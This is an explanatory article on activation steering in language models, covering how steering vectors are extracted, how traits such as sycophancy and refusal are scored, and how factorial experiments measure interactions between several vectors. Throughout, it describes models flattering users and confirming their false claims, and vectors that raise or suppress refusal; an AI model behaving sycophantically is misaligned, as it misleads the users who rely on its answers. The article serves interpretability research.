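# Steering a language model with several vectors at once to test whether its traits are separate

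## Steering vectors and the question of separate traits

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The numbers form a steering vector, a direction that strengthens or weakens one trait of the output, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or refusal. Developers use steering to control models, but it can also test how a model is organised inside. If two traits are separate, steering one should leave the other roughly unchanged, and steering both together should have about the same effect as the two separate effects combined. Experiments that apply several steering vectors at once test the second prediction.

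### The residual stream and what researchers add to it

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. For each token position the network holds a running vector, typically several thousand numbers long. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. This is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer's work in two steps, which look like this if *h* is the stream as it enters the layer and *m* an intermediate value:

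m = h + Attention(h)

next h = m + MLP(m)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, then transforms each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 joins the running sum and reaches every later layer.

Steering also assumes that a trait corresponds to a straight direction in this space, so that moving further along the direction means having more of the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions.

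The usual way to find one is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on examples that show the trait and on examples that do not, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (average of h with the trait) − (average of h without it)

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without. The vector would be the difference, (2, 0), because flattery raises the first number by 2 and does not change the second. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topic or grammar, but any accidental differences between them remain in the vector. To limit such differences, *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which steers personality traits, uses 200 pairs of sentences per trait and matches the sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax.

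To steer, the experimenter adds the vector back while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength. A positive value pushes towards the trait and a negative value away from it.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which takes the difference in activations between two prompts and adds it at the first token position. In December 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Nina Rimsky and colleagues, published at a conference in 2024) introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce noise and adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Most later work on traits builds on this second method.

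Several details of the method vary between papers and affect what a result means, including the length of the vector. *Persona Non Grata* scales each vector to length one, so a coefficient of 2 moves the stream by two units. Without that scaling, a coefficient of 2 moves it by twice the average difference between the two sets of examples, which may be a large distance for one trait and a small one for another. Two unscaled vectors with the same coefficient may therefore move the stream by quite different amounts, which complicates combining them.

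A steering vector's effect also depends on where the experimenter reads the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the injection method fixed and changed only the source text and the token positions. They counted a success when the output showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer existed, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average over three models. Vectors averaged over a finished answer, without the prompt, succeeded 19.8% of the time, although that text displayed the behaviour. Two laboratories can therefore derive rather different vectors for the same trait, and a finding about either vector is only indirect evidence about the trait.

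### The persona-vector pipeline

The most widely copied procedure comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which turned the difference in means into a largely standardized process. As Izawa and colleagues describe it, the procedure starts with five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. For sycophancy, one prompt tells the model to "use flattery and excessive agreement to build rapport", and its partner calls for respectful engagement instead. The model answers twenty questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses.

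Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, set out the remaining steps for a version with 40 questions and 400 responses per trait. A second language model, acting as a judge, rates how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a response to a trait-inducing prompt only if it scores above 50, and a response to the opposite prompt only if it scores below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored its instructions. They then average the activations over all tokens of each response, average again over the remaining responses on each side, and subtract one side's average from the other's. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps a response only if the judge gives it at least 50 for both trait expression and readability.

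That yields one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer and kept the one that steered best. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this was layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model for every trait. A fixed layer steers individual traits somewhat less strongly, but it suits combined steering because two vectors added at different layers differ in more than the trait they represent.

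### Trait scores, and why coherence stands beside them

Measuring a vector's effect requires a score for the trait. On multiple-choice questions, the score can be the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that shows the trait. Free text is harder to score. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count how often a model repeats a user's false claim, which they check against the known answer, and detect praise with a classifier, a small model they trained only for that purpose.

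Studies in the persona-vector line rely instead on the judge model's rating from 0 to 100. They seldom take the judge's single most likely number. The judge assigns some probability to many numbers, and the score is their weighted average. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the formula as

score = Σ k·exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓₖ), with k running from 0 to 100,

where ℓₖ is the judge's raw output value for the number k. A judge that puts 60% on 80 and 40% on 90 returns 84. Refusals need a rule of their own. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, treat them as missing data. That is harmless in most experiments but less so in one that steers refusal alongside sycophancy, since the sycophancy average then rests only on the questions that the model still answered.

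Izawa and colleagues checked such ratings by showing three people pairs of responses and asking them to pick the one with more of the trait. People and judge agreed on 92.8% of the choices for traits and 91.7% for coherence. But each pair contained one response that the judge had scored above 80 and one that it had scored between 10 and 30, so the check supports the judge only on large differences. It does not show that a difference of five or ten points is meaningful, and the effects at issue in combined steering may be no larger than that.

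The coherence score, a second rating from 0 to 100, measures whether the text still makes sense as an answer to the question. Without it, a trait score can mislead badly. Izawa and colleagues give an example in which a model told to be funny explains household recycling while a humour vector pushes it further toward humour.

| Coefficient | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
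| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

By the last rows the answer consists largely of the word "like". Humour falls from 91 to 56 because the text has broken down, so the fall is not evidence of a mechanism that opposes humour. Bas and Novak found the same pattern across 50 behaviours. As the coefficient increases, trait scores rise, peak at low to moderate values and then fall, while coherence drops throughout. The sum of two vectors is usually longer than either alone, so a combination can reach the range where trait scores fall even when neither vector does so by itself.

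Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for the coherence rating. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the free text was already incoherent. Researchers therefore use coherence ratings when choosing settings. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) picks the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence stays at 50 or more. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* maximises a product of the two scores, with an exponent of 0.7 on the trait and 0.3 on coherence, which allows some loss of coherence in exchange for a stronger trait.

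The two ratings are also not always independent. The coherence rubric that Izawa and colleagues print reserves a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, so a hallucination vector can't easily score high on both.

### One label, one or several dimensions

Sycophancy is what psychologists call a construct, a trait assumed to lie behind several observed behaviours. A researcher can observe a model praising a mediocre poem, or giving up a correct answer when the user objects, but can only infer the sycophancy. These behaviours may have a single cause inside the model, or they might equally have separate causes and share a name because people dislike them for similar reasons.

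The persona-vector pipeline cannot show whether praise and agreement are separate traits, because it combines them from the start. Its sycophancy prompts call for both together, and its judge gives a single rating for "excessive agreement, praise, and validation". Suppose praise and agreement were two directions, *p* and *a*. If the positive examples both flatter and agree, the difference in means is close to *p* + *a*. Adding this vector increases both behaviours and raises the judge's rating, so the vector appears to work. The result would be the same if praise and agreement were a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues make this point about earlier steering work and support it with a mathematical result by Nora Belrose, which shows that a difference-in-means vector still overlaps with the underlying concepts when its labels combine several of them.

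A user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the model's opinion, and the model calls the user brilliant and confirms the answer. A developer then subtracts a flattery vector, and the compliment disappears. If one dimension drives both flattery and agreement, the model should also become more likely to answer 6. If they have separate dimensions, the model may keep confirming the error in a plainer tone, and a developer who tracks only flattery will think the problem is solved. Conversely, a vector that reduces agreement could make the model dispute users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims can be steered separately.

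### Angles, single vectors and combinations

Researchers bring three kinds of test to such questions, and papers often pass from one to another without marking the step.

The simplest test is to compare the angles between the vectors. Cosine similarity shows how far two extracted directions overlap. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Because this comparison involves no steering, it cannot show that the model uses the directions independently when it writes, a limit that Vennemeyer and colleagues state. Other geometric measures have been poor guides to behaviour. Bas and Novak tested whether a wider gap between positive and negative examples predicts better steering, and found a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours, which is indistinguishable from zero.

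Steering with one vector while measuring several traits tests the model's behaviour. The experimenter applies the flattery vector alone and records both flattery and agreement with false claims. Any change in agreement is a cross-effect. This test can show that one trait changes while another does not, at the layers and coefficients tried. Much of the published evidence for separate traits comes from such tests. They don't show what the flattery vector would do in a model already steered by a second vector.

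Only steering with several vectors at once can show whether one vector's effect depends on the presence of another. In the full version of the test with two vectors, the experimenter runs the model with neither vector, with each alone, and with both, then compares their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects.

Many combined experiments do not use the full form. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered all 171 pairs of 19 traits in the open model Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at layer 20 and a coefficient of 2.5 each. They call a pair constructive if both traits still score at least 50 and neither falls more than 20 points below its best score under its own vector. They call it destructive if both fall by more than 20. These labels show whether the model can have both traits at once, which is useful in practice, but they do not measure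 an interaction. A second vector that would lower the first trait by 25 points on its own counts against the pair as much as one that does so only in combination with the first vector.

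## How a factorial steering experiment measures interaction

A two-by-two factorial design runs the model with neither steering vector, with each vector alone, and with both. The model answers the same prompts in all four conditions, and a judge or classifier scores both traits each time. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces factorial experiments to the 1840s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and the usual definitions to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates in the 1930s. Fisher argued that a researcher who varies one ingredient at a time learns nothing about how the ingredients affect each other. Steering with one vector at a time likewise can't show how the vectors affect each other.

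### Four scores and one interaction

Let Y(0), Y(A), Y(B) and Y(AB) stand for the score of one trait in the four conditions. Vector A has two effects on that score, one without B and one with it:

effect of A without B = Y(A) − Y(0)

effect of A with B = Y(AB) − Y(B)

Yates called the average of these two the main effect of A. The interaction is the second minus the first:

I = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0)

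Subtracting the additive prediction, Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(0), from the observed score Y(AB) gives the same number. The prediction subtracts the baseline, Y(0), once because adding Y(A) and Y(B) counts it twice.

A cross-effect is the effect of steering with vector A alone on the score for trait B. The effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A, which is one reason to score both traits. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours, one vector at a time, in each of three open models and scored 67 behaviours each time. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

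In an invented example, a model agrees with users' false claims 20% of the time without steering. A sycophancy vector raises the rate to 60%, a refusal vector lowers it to 15%, and the two together produce 30%. The additive prediction is 20 + 40 − 5 = 55%, so the interaction is 30 − 55 = −25 points. The sycophancy vector adds 40 points by itself but only 15 when the refusal vector is present, so its main effect, the average of the two, is 27.5 points and doesn't match its effect in either case.

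The refusal rates may explain the shortfall. Suppose they are as follows.

| Vectors applied | Agrees with false claim | Refuses | Agrees, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Sycophancy | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Refusal | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Additive prediction for both | 55% | 25% | 60% |
| Interaction | −25 points | +25 points | 0 |

Whenever this model answers, the sycophancy vector has its full effect. The combination produces less agreement because it produces more refusals than expected from the single vectors. Treating refusals as missing data would show no interaction, while counting every question would show a large one, and both calculations would be correct. The last column needs careful interpretation because the questions that a model still answers under a refusal vector may not be typical of the whole set.

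Three vectors require eight conditions, and each pair can interact as well as all three together. The three-way interaction measures how much the interaction between A and B changes when C is present:

I(ABC) = Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(0)

Not everyone uses the term this way. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a factorial experiment on prompts rather than vectors. They varied the output format, the persona and the urgency of programming requests to five OpenAI models. What they call the three-way interaction is the whole gap between the observed score and the additive prediction:

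Y(ABC) − Y(A) − Y(B) − Y(C) + 2Y(0)

This quantity equals the sum of the three pairwise interactions and I(ABC). If each pairwise interaction is −5 points and combining all three adds no further effect, the total is −15 even though I(ABC) is zero. Their largest value was −12.2 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini under a required JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The additive prediction clearly failed there, but a reader can't determine from that number alone whether all three constraints were necessary for the failure.

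### Interference without interaction

A trait can score lower under combined steering than under its own vector alone, even when the two vectors' effects are additive. For example, trait B might score 20 at baseline, 80 under its own vector, 0 under vector A and 60 under both. Adding vector A to B's vector lowers the score by 20 points, which is interference. But vector A also lowers the score by 20 points from baseline, so the additive prediction is 80 + 0 − 20 = 60. This equals the observed score, so the interaction is zero.

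Rearranging the definition of I gives the general relation:

Y(AB) − Y(B) = [Y(A) − Y(0)] + I

The left side is the change in trait B when vector A is added to B's own vector. The right side splits that change into A's cross-effect and the interaction. The split also reveals interactions that comparing the combination with B's vector alone would miss. Suppose trait B scores 20 at baseline, 80 under its own vector, 40 under A and 85 under both. Adding A to B's vector raises the score by 5 points, so there is no interference. But A's cross-effect is 20 points, so the predicted score under both was 100 and the interaction is −15.

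A negative cross-effect may come from a vector that contains part of the other trait, or from traits that oppose each other in the model, and single-vector steering is enough to find it. An interaction occurs only if the two vectors change each other's effects somewhere between the layer where they are added and the final score. The labels that Zeng and colleagues gave their 171 pairs reflect only the sum of the cross-effect and the interaction.

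### Interactions in published numbers

Few papers report interactions between steering vectors, but some report all the scores needed for the formula. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by applying one vector at layer 15 to every position of the prompt and a different vector at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer. They measured each reduction as a percentage of the gap in judged sycophancy between answers under a sycophantic instruction and answers under the opposite instruction. On 300 questions, the prompt intervention closed 54.5% of the gap, the response intervention closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%.

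Applying no intervention closes 0% of the gap by definition, so the additive prediction is 54.5 + 21.0 = 75.5%. The interaction is −0.6 points, which means the effects add almost perfectly.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that this result does not show that two separate mechanisms are at work, because the interventions differ in vector, layer, type of operation, the tokens they affect and their treatment of the first token of the answer. Both vectors are also for sycophancy, so the experiment does not test two traits. Since two vectors for what the researchers treat as one trait had nearly additive effects, additivity alone can't be evidence that two traits are separate.

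As early as 2023, Alex Turner, first author of the activation-addition paper, reported on the Alignment Forum that the effects of a sycophancy vector and few-shot prompting, which places example answers in the prompt, combined in "a basically additive fashion". He and his colleagues plotted how the vector changed the probability of a sycophantic answer, with one line for each kind of prompt, and the lines were roughly parallel. Parallel lines mean that the vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt, so the interaction is zero. In the smaller of the two Llama 2 models, however, the sycophantic examples had almost no effect, so parallel lines there are weak evidence that the effects add.

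In the same post, Turner combined the vector with fine-tuning, further training that raised or lowered the probability of sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge model rated 8% of the unmodified model's open-ended answers as sycophantic. Adding the vector raised the rate to 22%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 1%. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy raised the rate to 12.5%, and fine-tuning against it lowered the rate to 2%.

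| Fine-tuning | Vector | Observed | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | Added | 32.5% | 26.5% | +6 points |
| Towards sycophancy | Subtracted | 6% | 5.5% | +0.5 points |
| Against sycophancy | Added | 10% | 16% | −6 points |
| Against sycophancy | Subtracted | 2% | −5% | +7 points |

Turner calls the first combination superadditive, but he warns that it is a single data point and expects the effects in general to fall slightly short of additive. The last row shows a fault in the measure, because additivity predicts a rate of −5%. A rate cannot be negative, so the measured interaction had to be positive whatever happened inside the model.

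A later study suggests that log odds are a better scale for such cases. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a behaviour occurs and the probability that it doesn't. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers while steering it towards the same persona. They fitted a mathematical model in which the effects of the examples and the vector add in log odds, and its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the observed probabilities. Effects that add in log odds generally do not add in percentage points, so such a model could fit both Turner's roughly parallel lines and his unequal interactions.

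### Controls for a combined effect

The −25 points in the invented example could have little to do with refusal. Any second vector pushes the residual stream further from its usual values, which alone might weaken the first vector's effect. To check, the experimenter replaces vector B with a norm-matched control, a random or unrelated vector of the same length, and repeats the calculation. If A plus the control also scores 25 points below its prediction, the shortfall is not specific to refusal.

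Random vectors are an easier test to pass than vectors that carry some other meaning. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved judged scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant cross-effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that meaningful vectors were a harder test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They used function vectors, which make a model perform a simple word task. They built each vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task. The tasks were English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and changing present-tense verbs to the past in a Qwen model. They measured how much each vector raised the correct answer's log-probability relative to an alternative's. They scaled the results so that an effect of 1 equals the gain from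 replacing the final token's activations, at the chosen layer and all later ones, with those from a correctly worded prompt.

| Vector added, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Comparison vectors with some structure | none above 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | none above 0.085 | 0.175 |

The effect was selective in Llama, but in Qwen three structured vectors, including one for a different task, did at least as well as the vector for the task itself. A researcher with only the random control would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific. The experiment tested word tasks rather than traits, with one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues had picked the settings for a strong effect. Even so, the Qwen result is enough reason to include vectors for unrelated traits among the controls in a combined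 experiment.

Even if a random control vector has the same length as B, adding each to A can give sums of different lengths. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1.41. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the sum has length 1.73, and if it is −0.5, the sum has length 1. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to A, so A plus the random vector may be noticeably shorter than A plus B. Researchers can account for this by reporting the length of each sum, or by rescaling the sums to the same length as a further check.

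In the invented example, vector A raises agreement from 20% to 60%. Suppose that doubling its coefficient raises agreement only to 75%. The second dose then adds 15 points instead of 40, and the same formula, with a second copy of A in place of B, gives 75 − 60 − 60 + 20 = −25. This equals the interaction between A and the refusal vector, but here it shows only that the response flattens as steering gets stronger.

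Negative coefficients help separate the effect of a push's size from the effect of its direction. If A and B are perpendicular, A + B and A − B are equally long. A shortfall that appears with both therefore probably comes from the size of the push, while one that turns into a gain when B changes sign depends on B's direction. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) require a similar reversal in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* For example, a Paris vector must raise the probability of Paris-related words relative to words for a control concept such as Tokyo, the vector for the control concept must do the opposite, and random vectors must do neither.

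These results can change with steering strength, so testing a single pair of coefficients isn't enough. Wu and colleagues found that concept vectors, like trait vectors, lose some of their effect at high coefficients. They tested five Qwen3 models of increasing size, first with one layer and strength chosen by hand. The share of concepts that passed all their tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When they instead chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested on the rest, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The procedures differ, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, but the erratic pattern in the first set came largely from the choice of settings. An interaction measured at only one setting may also reflect that choice.

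A dose grid tests every coefficient of vector A with every coefficient of vector B, so five of each make 25 conditions. Ong and colleagues used a one-vector version. They chose five evenly spaced coefficients within the range where the text stayed intact and generated four answers per prompt at each. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. With two vectors, the fit also includes the product of the two coefficients, and the weight on that product estimates the interaction over the whole grid. Comparing models also requires a common unit of strength. Wu and colleagues set the added vector's length to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length, because the unscaled vectors had varied from 12% to 27% of that length across the Qwen3 models.

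The prompts should be the same in every condition. Some questions invite flattery more than others, so if the four conditions used different questions, those differences could be mistaken for an interaction. With shared prompts, the experimenter can calculate I for each prompt and average the results, which cancels out each prompt's general tendency to elicit the trait. The prompts must also allow both traits to appear. Ong and colleagues pooled six sets of prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones, because a side effect on a behaviour can't be detected if the prompts give that behaviour no chance to appear.

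Shared prompts also affect the statistics. Jadhav and colleagues compared pairs of conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changes. If b items pass only in the first condition and c only in the second, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). This test suits two conditions, but an interaction involves four. A simple alternative is to resample the prompts many times, recalculate I each time and see how much it varies. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu resample questions this way for their own comparisons. They count questions rather than answers as the independent observations, since several answers to the same question are not independent.

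### Sample size and the number of pairs

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. Suppose each condition has n prompts and individual scores have standard deviation σ, so that each condition's average has variance σ²/n. The main effect of A is half of a sum and difference of four averages, and the interaction is a sum and difference of the same four without the half. Treating the four averages as independent gives

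variance of the main effect = ¼ × 4σ²/n = σ²/n

variance of I = 4σ²/n

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice as large, so estimating it as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many prompts. With 400 prompts per condition and rates near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 points for a main effect and 5 for an interaction. An interaction of −25 points would be easy to distinguish from zero, but one of −8 would not. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 2.5 points would take 1,600 prompts per condition. Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces both errors, but if all conditions are equally correlated, the interaction still needs about four times as many prompts for the same precision. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many prompts.

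Walwyn and colleagues object to "four times" as a general rule, and the disagreement is about definitions. Yates defined the interaction as half of I, which has the same standard error as a main effect. But this also halves the value, so an I of 10 points becomes a Yates interaction of 5, and the evidence for it is no stronger. The multiple also depends on which effect the interaction is compared with. The effect of A without B uses only two of the four conditions and has variance 2σ²/n, so an interaction of equal size needs only twice the sample that effect does.

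Medical researchers often assume that treatments don't interact. The ISIS-2 trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that the drugs' effects would add, so they could use every patient in both comparisons. A steering experiment that tests for separate traits can't assume additivity, because that is what it tests, and it shouldn't copy sample sizes that depend on that assumption. In 1935 the statistician Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size. Yates replied that only factorial experiments can assess interactions at all. Observations are much easier to collect from a language model than from patients or fields, and Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model.

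When an experimenter tests many pairs, some interactions will look real by chance. Among 171 pairs with no true interactions, a 5% significance threshold would produce about nine false positives if the experimenter tested one score per pair, and about 17 if they tested a score for each trait in the pair. The largest measured interactions also tend to be overestimates, because interactions inflated by chance are more likely to rank among the largest.

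Ong and colleagues faced this problem with their cross-effects, which numbered more than 3,000 per model. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to that rank. This aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results at or below 5%. Between 33% and 50% of the cross-effects passed. When Ong and colleagues estimated all the cross-effects separately on two groups of prompts, the rank correlations between the two sets were 0.73 to 0.86. Repeating the measurements on new prompts would be equally informative for interactions and would also correct the overestimates.

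### What four hypotheses predict

An interaction is evidence about traits only if competing explanations predict different results. The table lists four such explanations, assuming two vectors that each strengthen their own trait.

| Hypothesis | Each vector alone | Both vectors | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared dimension | Each vector changes both traits, in a fairly constant ratio | Scores match a larger dose of either vector; no interaction where the dose response is straight | A double dose of A gives the same result, and opposite signs cancel |
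| Separate, independent traits | Cross-effects are no larger than those of norm-matched controls | Each trait scores as it does under its own vector; interaction near zero | The result holds across the dose grid and for both signs |
| Separate traits that compete for the same output | Cross-effects are small while the other trait is rare | At least one trait falls short, most of all when both vectors are strong | The shortfall shrinks when the answer has room for both traits |
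| Separate traits that share a later processing stage | Cross-effects may be near zero | One or both traits fall short | The shortfall remains when there is room for both, and other vectors that depend on the stage cause it too |

The first two rows can both give an interaction of zero, but they differ in their cross-effects. A claim of independence therefore needs small cross-effects as well as an interaction near zero. The sycophancy result of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu meets only the interaction requirement, because both interventions changed the same trait. Large cross-effects don't prove that the traits overlap, because vectors from mixed examples may each carry part of the other trait even when the traits are separate.

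The last two rows are harder to tell apart. A model can't refuse a question outright and also agree with the claim in it, so the refusal example fits the third hypothesis. The refusal rates in its table support this. Flattery and agreement can appear in the same paragraph, so if they weakened each other, a shared stage would be more likely, though a habit of writing short answers could have the same effect. Scores near either end of their scale can also create or hide an interaction under any of the four hypotheses.

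### Sternberg's additive-factors method

Psychologists have long used additivity to infer hidden processes. In 1969, the American psychologist Saul Sternberg set out the additive-factors method, using reaction times. In one of his tasks, people memorised a short list of digits, saw a test digit and indicated as fast as they could whether it was on the list. They took longer when the test digit was hard to read or the list was longer. Sternberg reasoned that if one stage identifies the digit and a later stage searches memory, the total time is the sum of the stage times, so the two delays should add. In practised participants, they nearly did. Delays from two factors that slow the same stage need not add, and Sternberg took an interaction between factors as a sign that they share a stage.

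The inference assumes that the stages run one after another without overlapping and that each factor affects only its own stage. A factor may change how long its stage takes, but not what the stage passes to the next. The measure must also be one in which separate contributions add, as times do.

Steering fits these assumptions poorly. A trait score has no natural unit comparable to milliseconds, and a steering vector is meant to change what one layer passes to the next. The vector also isn't confined to one stage, because the residual stream carries it through every later layer. Shih and colleagues tested how long the vector needs to be present by adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. Its effect on the task survived only when they subtracted it late in the network, at depths where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer. The later layers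 apparently still depended on the vector itself, rather than on a result that an early stage had already computed from it.

Sternberg's factors were also ordinary variations in a task, whereas steering vectors may be far outside a model's usual range. The function vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the model's activations on correct and scrambled prompts. When they scaled the vectors down to that natural difference, the effects fell from 0.544 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.824 to 0.017 in Llama. An interaction between full-strength vectors may therefore reflect how a model handles two very large changes to its activations more than how its traits combine in ordinary use.

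## Why the effects of two vectors may not add up

The effects of two steering vectors can fail to add up at any stage between the layer where the experimenter adds the vectors and the scoring of the finished text. The vectors may partly cancel before the model processes them. Later layers may respond to one vector differently when the other is present. One behaviour may leave no room in the answer for the other. The score may compress large changes or hide small ones. Only some of these causes are relevant to whether the two traits are separate.

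### The length and direction of the sum

Let a and b be vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Adding a with coefficient α and b with coefficient β moves the residual stream by a distance of

√(α² + β² + 2αβc)

The movement along a is α + βc, and the movement along b is β + αc. The table gives these values when α and β are both 1.

| Cosine similarity | Length of the sum | Movement along each vector | Angle between the sum and each vector |
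|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.5 | 30° |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 45° |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60° |

When two steering vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding both moves the residual stream 1.5 times as far along each vector's direction as adding that vector alone. At a cosine similarity of −0.5, adding both moves it half as far.

When two vectors differ in length, their sum points closer to the direction of the longer one. For example, if two perpendicular vectors have lengths 2.8 and 1, their sum lies 20° from the longer one and 70° from the shorter one, although the shorter one still contributes its full length in its own direction. If the cosine between them is −0.45 instead, the net movement along the shorter vector is 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so the combination moves the residual stream slightly away from the trait that the shorter vector should strengthen.

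Both numbers come from Llama-3.2-3B, though not from the same pair of vectors. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the lengths of the model's unscaled trait vectors differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7. At layer 14 the factor was 1.4, and a different trait had the longest vector. The cosine of −0.45 was between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at layer 14. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the difference in length but leaves the overlap.

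Shrinking the sum back to length 1 also weakens each vector in it. If the vectors are perpendicular, each keeps 71% of its strength, so both traits may score lower for that reason alone. Rescaled sums are therefore useful for checking the main result but can't replace it.

### Overlap and curvature

Whether the geometry of the sum produces an interaction depends on how the rest of the model responds. Write f(h) for a trait score as a function of the residual stream h at the layer where both vectors enter, looking at a single token position for simplicity. For small pushes,

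f(h + αa + βb) ≈ f(h) + α·gᵀa + β·gᵀb + ½α²·aᵀHa + ½β²·bᵀHb + αβ·aᵀHb

Here g lists the slopes of f, one for each number in the stream, and gᵀa is the slope in the direction of a. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how each slope changes as each number changes. The two squared terms describe how each vector's own effect curves as its coefficient grows. They also occur in the single-vector conditions, so they cancel in the interaction formula, as does everything else except the last term. The interaction is therefore approximately αβ·aᵀHb, where aᵀHb is how much the slope along a changes for each unit that the stream moves along b.

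If f is linear, H is zero and there is no interaction, however much the vectors overlap. Suppose the score for trait B is the movement along b, the cosine between the vectors is 0.5 and both coefficients are 2. Because of the overlap, vector A alone raises the score by 1, which is a cross-effect. Vector B alone raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 3, so there is no interaction.

Curvature can produce the opposite result. Suppose the stream has two numbers, x and y, both starting at zero, and the score is their product. A vector that raises only x leaves the score at 0, and so does a vector that raises only y. Adding both vectors with coefficients of 2 gives a score of 4. The vectors are perpendicular, yet the entire effect comes from their interaction. The interaction depends on whether a is perpendicular to Hb, which the angle between a and b doesn't determine.

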